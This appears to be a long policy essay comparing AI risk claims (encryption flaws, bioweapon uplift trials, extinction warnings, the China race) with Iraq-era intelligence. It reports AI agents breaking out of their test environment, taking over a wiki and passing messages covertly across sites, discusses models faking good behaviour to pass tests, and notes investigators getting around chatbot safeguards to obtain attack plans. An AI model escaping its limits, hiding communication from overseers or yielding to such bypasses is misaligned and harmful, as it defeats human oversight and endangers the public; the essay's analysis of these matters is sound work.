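Mathematics also allows a kind of demonstration that was impossible with Iraqi weapons. Outsiders could create a new encryption key, keep the answer secret and ask the company to find it. A correct answer would show that the company can do what it says, without revealing how. If a full-sized key would take too much computing power, they could use a smaller one, but experts would then have to estimate how much more computing power a full-sized key would need.

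When details are published later, outsiders can check the claims. In July 2026 Anthropic described a weakness that Mythos had found in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. HAWK's keys would have to be twice as large to give the same security, which removes much of its appeal. Another result that month concerned AES, one of the most widely used encryption methods, and *The New York Times* reported flaws in "tough-to-crack" encryption. Because Anthropic had published the details, the security expert Jon Callas (2026) could explain in a mailing-list post, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, that the attack was "not really a big deal". It applied only to a reduced version of AES and needed an impossible amount of data.

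Anthropic could publish these findings safely because HAWK was only a candidate and nobody relies on the reduced AES. Outsiders have to wait longest to see the findings that would do the most harm if published. A company can at least promise a publication date and release a digital fingerprint of its report now, so that outsiders can later check that the report hasn't been changed. CIRG also asked companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. A list of successes without the failures makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

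Tests of released models are the easiest check to arrange, since anyone with access can repeat them. AISI's tests showed how useful this kind of check can be for claims about hacking. It is less useful for the encryption claim, because the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased, and the two companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping with such attacks. If a public model fails to find such weaknesses, its safeguards may be working, or it may be less capable than the unreleased model.

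## AI and biological weapons, a worst case that can be tested

Outsiders can test the claim that AI models will help people make biological weapons, though they cannot yet examine the weaknesses that AI companies say they have found in encryption. Researchers give one group a model and another group only a search engine, set both the same task, and measure the difference in results, which is called the uplift.

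### What the claim covers

The popular claim is that a chatbot lets untrained people do what used to take specialists. Anthropic uses two narrower versions. In its September 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model crosses a higher threshold, for new weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Evidence for one version may do little to support another, since a model that saves an expert weeks of reading may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

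An attacker needs four things, and tests of a model reach only some of them:

| What an attacker needs | What can test it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Exam questions and written plans |
| Practical skill | Trials in a laboratory |
| Materials and equipment | Written plans, in part |
| Intent | No test of a model |

Because an attacker needs all four, help with just one has a limited effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wants to attack has a 20 percent chance of working out a sound plan, a 5 percent chance of managing the laboratory work and a 10 percent chance of getting the materials. If these chances are independent, one such person in a thousand succeeds. A model that always supplied a sound plan would raise this to one in 200. Nearly all would still fail, but the fivefold increase could matter a great deal because a successful attack could cause a pandemic.

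The little public evidence about intent concerns scientists and states rather than novices. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. In an August article on its biology filters, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. Trials with novices do not measure how much a model would help scientists or state programmes.

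### Plans on paper

The first controlled studies found little evidence that AI models would help people carry out a biological attack. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan one. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. In an OpenAI experiment published in 2024, 50 biologists and 50 students worked with or without GPT-4, and the gains were again too small to be statistically significant. Both results helped test the warnings made at the time, but today's models are far more capable.

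Anthropic found more uplift in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other large developers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues call the uplift in Anthropic's trial notable and say it contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

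Three developers published further trials in 2026. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, Amazon's researchers worked with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, and Reflection described a trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Trial | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | 12 biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol in up to 16 hours | 6 people with the internet only, and 10 with an older Claude | 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, against 6.6 with the older Claude; significantly better than the internet group |
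| Gupta and colleagues, July | People with little relevant education planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | A search engine | Confirmed uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Reflection, November | A small group of novices wrote a plan | Kimi K3, a rival open model | Not statistically significant |

The trials used different comparisons because they were designed to answer different questions. Reflection wanted to know what releasing its model would add to the help already available. A model could add nothing by that measure and still be dangerous, if the model it was compared with was dangerous too. Anthropic said in its April report that it measured uplift against the tools of 2023, a comparison that includes three years of progress by the whole industry. The same model could therefore show a large uplift in one company's report and none in another's.

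Anthropic had said it would consider the April result notable if people using Mythos made fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average. They averaged more than twice that, and any one of those errors would have made the procedure fail. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos to plan a catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Small groups like these give erratic results. In the protocol trial, for example, people using Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5, though the earlier group had an extra day.

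Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models from 2025 raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a ratio of about 3.4. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups tried, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices still got most answers wrong, and none of them did any laboratory work.

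### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work, according to an article from METR (2026), a group that tests AI models. The article was written by one of the people who had tried to find out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site brought 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together modelled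 the steps of producing a virus.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and generally got further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or may have more than doubled their chances. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

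So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate uplift, though it is better evidence against a very large one. In the same way, an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence if the inspectors would probably have missed what they were looking for. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could have got them.

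The original analysis of one difficult task counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. This suggested that lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked, which made the success rate 41 percent instead of 21. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

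Better advice might not have brought the others up to 41 percent, because the 29 may have been more capable to begin with. But the reanalysis still weakens the argument that the need for practical skill protects the public. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that inexperience is a poor security strategy because the simplest misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They rely on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but experienced people can forget how hard the basics were. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of Active Site's AI group to complete the core sequence, but only 5 percent did.

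*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts the Active Site trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is a fair reading of the evidence on 2025 models. No published laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested a 2026 model, although Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

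### The watchdog's test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots produced information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. None of the attacks involved biological weapons. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the chatbots assembled existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

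The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* adds that the chatbots did this "when asked to". The prompts triggered safeguards every time, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. Getting the plans was therefore harder than the headline implies, though the safeguards were still weaker than users might assume. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in biology, where about 90 percent of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

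A model's attack plan shows that the model can supply some of the knowledge for an attack. It does not show uplift over a search engine, because GAO reported no comparison between the two. GAO's investigators are also professionals, and GAO acknowledged that the time needed could depend on the user's experience. Nobody tried to carry out the plans. That matters more for a biological weapon than for a shooting, because a biological weapon takes far more skill to make.

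Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that, if Congress did not act, a major attack planned with AI was a matter of when, not if. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one of her first hearings will be on AI. The test gives her good reason to ask the companies about their safeguards, but it does not support a prediction that an attack is certain.

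### What would change their minds

Cheney could not name any Iraqi disclosure that would have satisfied him, but most people arguing about AI and biology have made claims that a trial could contradict. Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to give more uplift, so a large laboratory trial that found none would count against that expectation. If novices with a 2026 model regularly finished the whole sequence, it would be hard to keep arguing that a lack of practical skill stops them. The Amazon trial used criteria set in advance and did not confirm uplift in three of the four weapons categories. GAO would have had much less to report if the safeguards had held.

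In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw Active Site's results and one another's forecasts.

Anthropic's position is harder to test. It can reach negative verdicts, as in June 2026, when it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gave only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. It has also concluded that none of its models crosses the higher threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In its September report, Anthropic said it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the lower threshold, and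 it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. Mythos Preview had fallen below the mark in the protocol trial but passed it on several automated tests. When results conflict like this, it is unclear which result would show that a model falls short.

### When "cannot rule out" is prudence

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out dangerous uplift, according to a summary of its *System card*. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" will always be true, because no trial can exclude every small effect. Even the Active Site trial could not exclude a doubling. If the phrase were enough to justify any response at all, it would work like the one percent doctrine.

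The phrase is much more defensible as a reason for a limited precaution. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, advises policymakers to ask what evidence would challenge a claimed risk, and whether it will arrive in time. In biology, that evidence usually arrives late. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. A company that waited for proof would always be acting on evidence about old models.

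Precaution becomes a problem when it replaces investigation. Anthropic says that once safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but the claim that justifies the safeguards then gets less scrutiny.

Zhang and colleagues would explicitly put the burden of proof on governments and developers, requiring them either to show that models "do not meaningfully reduce the difficulty of dangerous biology" or to build much stronger safeguards. Officials also put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to account for weapons it had destroyed in secret more than ten years earlier. A developer can meet the burden more easily than Iraq could, since it has the model and can pay for a trial. Drug companies carry a similar burden. But a developer can meet it only if someone defines beforehand how much help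 counts as "meaningful", as the Amazon researchers tried to do.

The two claims also supported actions with very different consequences. A biology filter blocks some legitimate research, because work on medicines can resemble work on weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a blood pressure drug developed from snake venom. Delaying such research could lead to deaths that nobody would be able to count. But a company can relax a filter within days if it proves too strict, whereas nobody could reverse the invasion of Iraq.

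Releasing a model for anyone to download also cannot be undone, which is a reason for more caution beforehand. A legal ban on such releases would burden researchers and smaller companies much more than a filter does. To justify a ban, a government would need an estimate of how much a new model adds to the risk from those already public. Reflection tried to measure this, but its study had too few participants to give an answer.

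## Warnings of extinction and of losing to China, and whose authority counts

Researchers cannot run a trial to find out whether AI will kill everyone, or whether a rival country with better AI would dominate the world, as they can to measure how much a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory. People who warn of either outcome are asking the public to trust their judgement about something that has never happened. Most who warn of extinction want AI development to slow down, while most who warn about China want it to speed up.

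### From one sentence in 2023 to a resignation in 2026

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, date or cause, so people with very different views could sign it, and critics had little to test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* agreed that AI needed an urgent response but argued that nuclear winter, in which damage spreads unpredictably from one system to another, was a better comparison than nuclear war.

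By September 2026 people inside the companies were giving more specific warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can improve itself further. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

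Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making models pursue the aims people intend. He replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc dropped the word "clearly" and restated this as the company "is not on a path to finding one", much as qualifications were dropped from officials' claims about Iraq.

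Senator Bernie Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent critic of the direction AI is taking; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), nobody from the main AI companies was on the programme. In that respect, the briefing was an improvement on those senators got about Iraq in 2002. But the programme also had no speaker known for thinking the danger is exaggerated.

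### Who gains from the warning

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives do the reverse of tobacco executives, who responded to evidence against cigarettes in 1953 by asking for more research. In his account, AI executives talk about future catastrophes, which makes existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of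 AI*, makes a similar argument about the harms of data centres and military uses of AI.

This account explains why executives might welcome the warning, but not where it came from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger, in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Kayser-Bril has no evidence that the executives agreed on a strategy, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the warning worked.

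In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, called the idea of extinction by AI "massively, colossally dumb" and said large companies did not want to compete with free models. But the journalist Ken Klippenstein notes in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026) that LeCun and Ng have interests too. Both champion models that anyone can download and modify, and a law requiring a licence to release a powerful model would hurt those models most. Readers who ignored everyone with a stake in the answer would lose many of the best-informed people on both sides.

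Some people have given something up to warn of extinction. Coxon left a career in the industry, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but he has said publicly that the company has no plan, which seems unlikely to be marketing. Such behaviour is good evidence that they are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, since Kenneth Pollack was sincere about Iraq and still wrong. Warning can also bring rewards, including attention and donations to organisations that exist to reduce the danger.

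Critics have a stronger case when they object to the numbers. Hubinger called his figure a personal view and showed no calculation behind it. He also did not say how confident he was in it, so readers cannot tell whether one surprising experiment would move his estimate to 2 percent or 40 percent. American intelligence analysts are expected to state their confidence under rules adopted after Iraq.

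Other experts' estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and over a third gave at least 10 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, was 0.38 percent. Hubinger's figure is within the range of expert opinion, although it covers a decade, a much shorter period than most of these people were considering. The superforecasters had less at stake than the researchers but knew less about AI. Both sets of answers predate today's models.

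LeCun and Ng can at least dispute Hubinger's estimate in public, whereas the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists could not go on television in 2002 to contradict Condoleezza Rice.

### Which parts anyone can test

Humanity's survival over the next ten years would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's number. Suppose someone thinks two views equally likely, one that puts the chance of extinction in that period at 10 percent and another that puts it at 0.1 percent. Survival has a 90 percent chance under the first view and a 99.9 percent chance under the second, so if humanity survives, belief in the first view should fall only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

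The steps that are supposed to lead to extinction are easier to test:

| Step | What could count for or against it |
|---|---|
| AI does most AI research by itself | Tests of how long and difficult a task a model can finish alone |
| Models pursue aims nobody gave them | Experiments that tempt models to cheat, and incidents in ordinary use |
| Models escape monitoring and correction | Trials in which a model tries to get past its monitors |
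| Companies carry on despite the warning signs | What they release after serious incidents |
| People lose control for good and die out | Nothing that would arrive in time |

Some evidence already exists on the second and third steps. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face, they took over a German wiki for two months. In September six research groups reported that the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages to one another. These incidents show that present models can act outside their developers' limits for weeks. They do not show that the agents wanted to harm anyone, or that people would be unable to stop a more capable model. Outsiders uncovered some of this, so the public does not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

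Evidence could also weaken the warning. The second step would look less likely if models became much more capable and misbehaved less often, even when they had an opportunity and no sign that anyone was watching. Some researchers would object that a dangerous model might behave well to pass the test. It might, but anyone who explains every good result that way has made the claim unfalsifiable, as officials did over Iraq. Researchers can estimate how often their tests would miss a model that was pretending by training models to deceive and checking how many the tests detect.

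The last step of the argument, from published incidents to human extinction, remains a matter of judgement. Someone can accept every incident and still think people would regain control, or that a disaster would kill many people but not all. AI researchers know more than others about how models behave, but nobody is an expert on whether humanity will go extinct.

### The claim that China will win

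In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain". Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race" that the country must not lose (Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). AI companies make this argument too. In a 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement two years earlier.

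The argument against slowing down starts from a true premise, that China is trying to take the lead in AI. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators in March 2026 that China was the most capable competitor in AI and aimed to replace the United States as the leader by 2030 (Gabbard (2026)). But China may not achieve that aim, and Gabbard did not say that the leading country would gain decisive power over the other, which is the claim the argument mostly depends on.

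The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, attacks this argument in detail. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules and winning the race. He says it rests on three false promises:

- Speed brings a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread quickly, and cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.
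- Regulation holds back innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
- Deregulation improves national security. Abiri answers that it makes disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, and that these would endanger every country.

His first answer is the strongest, though the figures are from 2025. In late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the leading American ones. The true gap is harder to judge because American companies had stronger models they had not released. Copying may explain part of China's progress. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused China of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, in which a developer trains its model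 on the answers of someone else's (Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, American companies that race ahead are partly helping their rivals advance, and slowing down would shrink their lead less than it seems.

Abiri's other answers are weaker. Much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation concerns pollution, as he acknowledges, and a factory filter is not much like a safety test for a language model. He also exaggerates some threats while arguing against an inflated one. He writes that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands" and "guarantees" that countries will deploy systems they cannot control. The laboratory trials with novices do not support the first claim, and nobody has the evidence to guarantee the second.

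The best defence of the race claim accepts that the gap is small. If Chinese companies are only months behind, even a short delay could let them take the lead. This might not usually matter much, but if AI soon does most of the research on new AI, a company six months ahead could achieve in those six months what used to take years. A small lead could then grow very quickly, and the speed at which older models spread would be a poor guide to how long it would last. A government that uses AI for surveillance and propaganda might be the one to benefit.

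This defence depends on the same premise as Coxon's warning, that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. Anyone who argues for racing on that basis has to explain why such a system would stay under American control. The defence also depends on how long a particular safeguard would take. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a testing rule delays every release by one month. If the delays do not accumulate, the Americans would still be five months ahead. A year-long pause would put them six months behind, assuming Chinese companies could keep up their pace without American models to copy. Officials who say the country must not slow down rarely give such numbers.

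Fear of China can also lead to different policies. Mast and Banks were speaking at an event on export controls, which are meant to slow China's progress and do not require weaker safety rules at home. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as also competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. A country can be ahead in one race and behind in another, so it is unclear what "losing" would mean.

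### Safety as a question of survival

Talk of a race shifts the burden of proof in the debate about AI safety. A developer has to produce evidence when the main question is whether its model is safe enough to release, but if the main question is whether America will survive a Chinese victory, the developer's critics have to explain why they would take that risk. Bessent made this shift when he was asked to think about the dangers of AI and named a foreign country. By describing the race as moral, Banks also makes its opponents sound unpatriotic, a problem that Democrats faced in 2002.

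A government should ask whether a safety rule would help a hostile state, just as it had to ask after September 11 whether Iraq might arm terrorists. But the claim that safety rules would help China win becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters treat any gap between the countries as evidence for it. They can say that there is no time for rules when China is close behind, and that the lack of rules has worked well when China is far behind. They could avoid this by saying how large a lead would be enough for them to accept a given safeguard.

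Extinction warnings can also reframe debate, which is Kayser-Bril's main complaint. A politician considering the end of humanity may have little patience for a dispute about biased hiring software. Klippenstein objects to both warnings because they make AI a national security matter, which officials then treat as too important for the public to interfere in.

### What the intelligence agencies say

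Klippenstein advises readers to listen to the spy agencies instead. In his article of 14 September 2026, he wrote that they believed AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He quoted three sentences about AI from their Annual Threat Assessment and called them "the sum total" of what the agencies had to say about its dangers. One was about the need for people to keep control of the machines, but none mentioned extinction or superintelligence.

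He is right about extinction, but the agencies said much more than three sentences. When Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March, she warned of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Her warning is vague, but it describes a danger from AI itself, which is hard to call a magnified version of an old threat. She also said that AI would probably accelerate threats from hackers, and cited an extortion operation in August 2025 that used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services.

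Some of Klippenstein's evidence is also old. He quotes a Homeland Security assessment from September 2024, which says that AI is "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats. Even Gabbard's testimony came three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos and four months before the Hugging Face breach. By June the agencies sounded much less calm. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said of AI's effect on hacking, "The timeline is not years, it is months." SecurityBrief UK lists the NSA's cybersecurity director among those who endorsed the statement. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reports that on 1 September the House Intelligence Committee warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like September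 11.

None of these warnings was about extinction. That omission would count for a lot if the agencies had investigated the risk and found it small, but nothing in the public assessment suggests that they did. Their expertise is mainly in foreign governments and armed groups, which makes them a better authority on what China is trying to do than on how a superintelligent machine would behave. Gabbard said that the assessment followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, and her testimony repeatedly praised his leadership. The agencies may therefore have left out extinction because they think it unimportant, because they have not studied it, or because the White House has other priorities.

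The committee's phrase, "failure of imagination," doesn't help people judge which disasters are likely. People can imagine any number of them, including an Iraqi bomb in an American city. Still, a failure of imagination is a real kind of mistake, and the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks made the term famous.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

On the day Klippenstein's article appeared, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". This was threat deflation. A sceptic can reasonably say that extinction is very unlikely, or that nobody has shown how it would happen. But calling the fears a hoax accuses people such as Coxon and Hinton of deliberate deception, and Trump offered no evidence of that. Six months earlier, his director of national intelligence had told the Senate that machines might act by themselves against Americans'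 interests.

On 19 September Trump wrote that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth, and that it would look for "BAD", which the existing courts could deal with. Lind (2026) defends this approach in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* and says that Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had reached a similar conclusion. Khan did write that AI companies were already subject to the law, but she also wanted officials to pursue new measures. Lind has a good point that AI is used in many fields with different dangers, and that hasty laws are often bad. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, so relying on them makes sense only if a country can recover from the worst harms.

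In November, Trump moved from denying the danger to accepting limited precautions. Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Officials can therefore inflate one threat while understating another, and the two errors may support the same policy. Many of those who want proof that AI could escape human control apply a double standard, because they do not ask for proof that a Chinese lead of a few months would be decisive. Both predictions depend on guesses about machines that do not exist yet. The Bush administration had a motive to exaggerate because it wanted to act, whereas a government that wants an industry to grow has a motive to play down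 the dangers.

### How a shock could settle the argument

Arguments about evidence may matter less than the next disaster. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI, describes several groups competing for influence over Bush's foreign policy in early 2001. Its author admits to not being an expert on the war. One group had wanted to remove Saddam since the 1990s, but none was dominant. The September 11 attacks seemed to confirm that group's view that rogue states were dangerous and America should use its power, and the group won the argument even though Iraq had not carried out the attacks.

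The author's lesson for AI is that a disaster far short of extinction could make extreme policies possible, including ones with little connection to it. If criminals used AI to kill thousands of people, for example, power might pass to those who worry most about machines taking over. The author seems somewhat sympathetic to that group, but warns that it could choose bad policies or carry them out terribly, as the Bush administration did in Iraq.

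Polls found majority support for invading Iraq months before the administration began its campaign for an invasion, which casts doubt on the post's claim that the public did not call for one until then. Similar latent public feeling about AI could exist before any disaster.

One reader of the post quoted the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Another pointed out that 15 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were Saudi, yet nobody had a plan ready for invading Saudi Arabia, because America depended too much on Arab oil. Leaders will consider a wider range of policies after a shock, but they still face some constraints.

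Several groups already have responses ready for an AI disaster. Some want to halt the development of superintelligence, some want to beat China, and others want stricter enforcement of existing law. Sanders responded to the Hugging Face breach by inviting people who had already been warning about AI, which is a small example of how an event can help one of these groups. His response was reasonable, because a model's escape from its developer's control is evidence about the danger they describe.

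The connection between an attack and the threat it is cited to prove could be much weaker next time. September 11 showed that terrorists were willing to kill thousands of Americans, but not that Saddam would help them. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan a bombing, the attack would be strong evidence that the chatbot's safeguards had failed, but poor evidence that AI was about to escape human control or that China was about to win the AI race. People who already believed either claim would probably cite the attack anyway.
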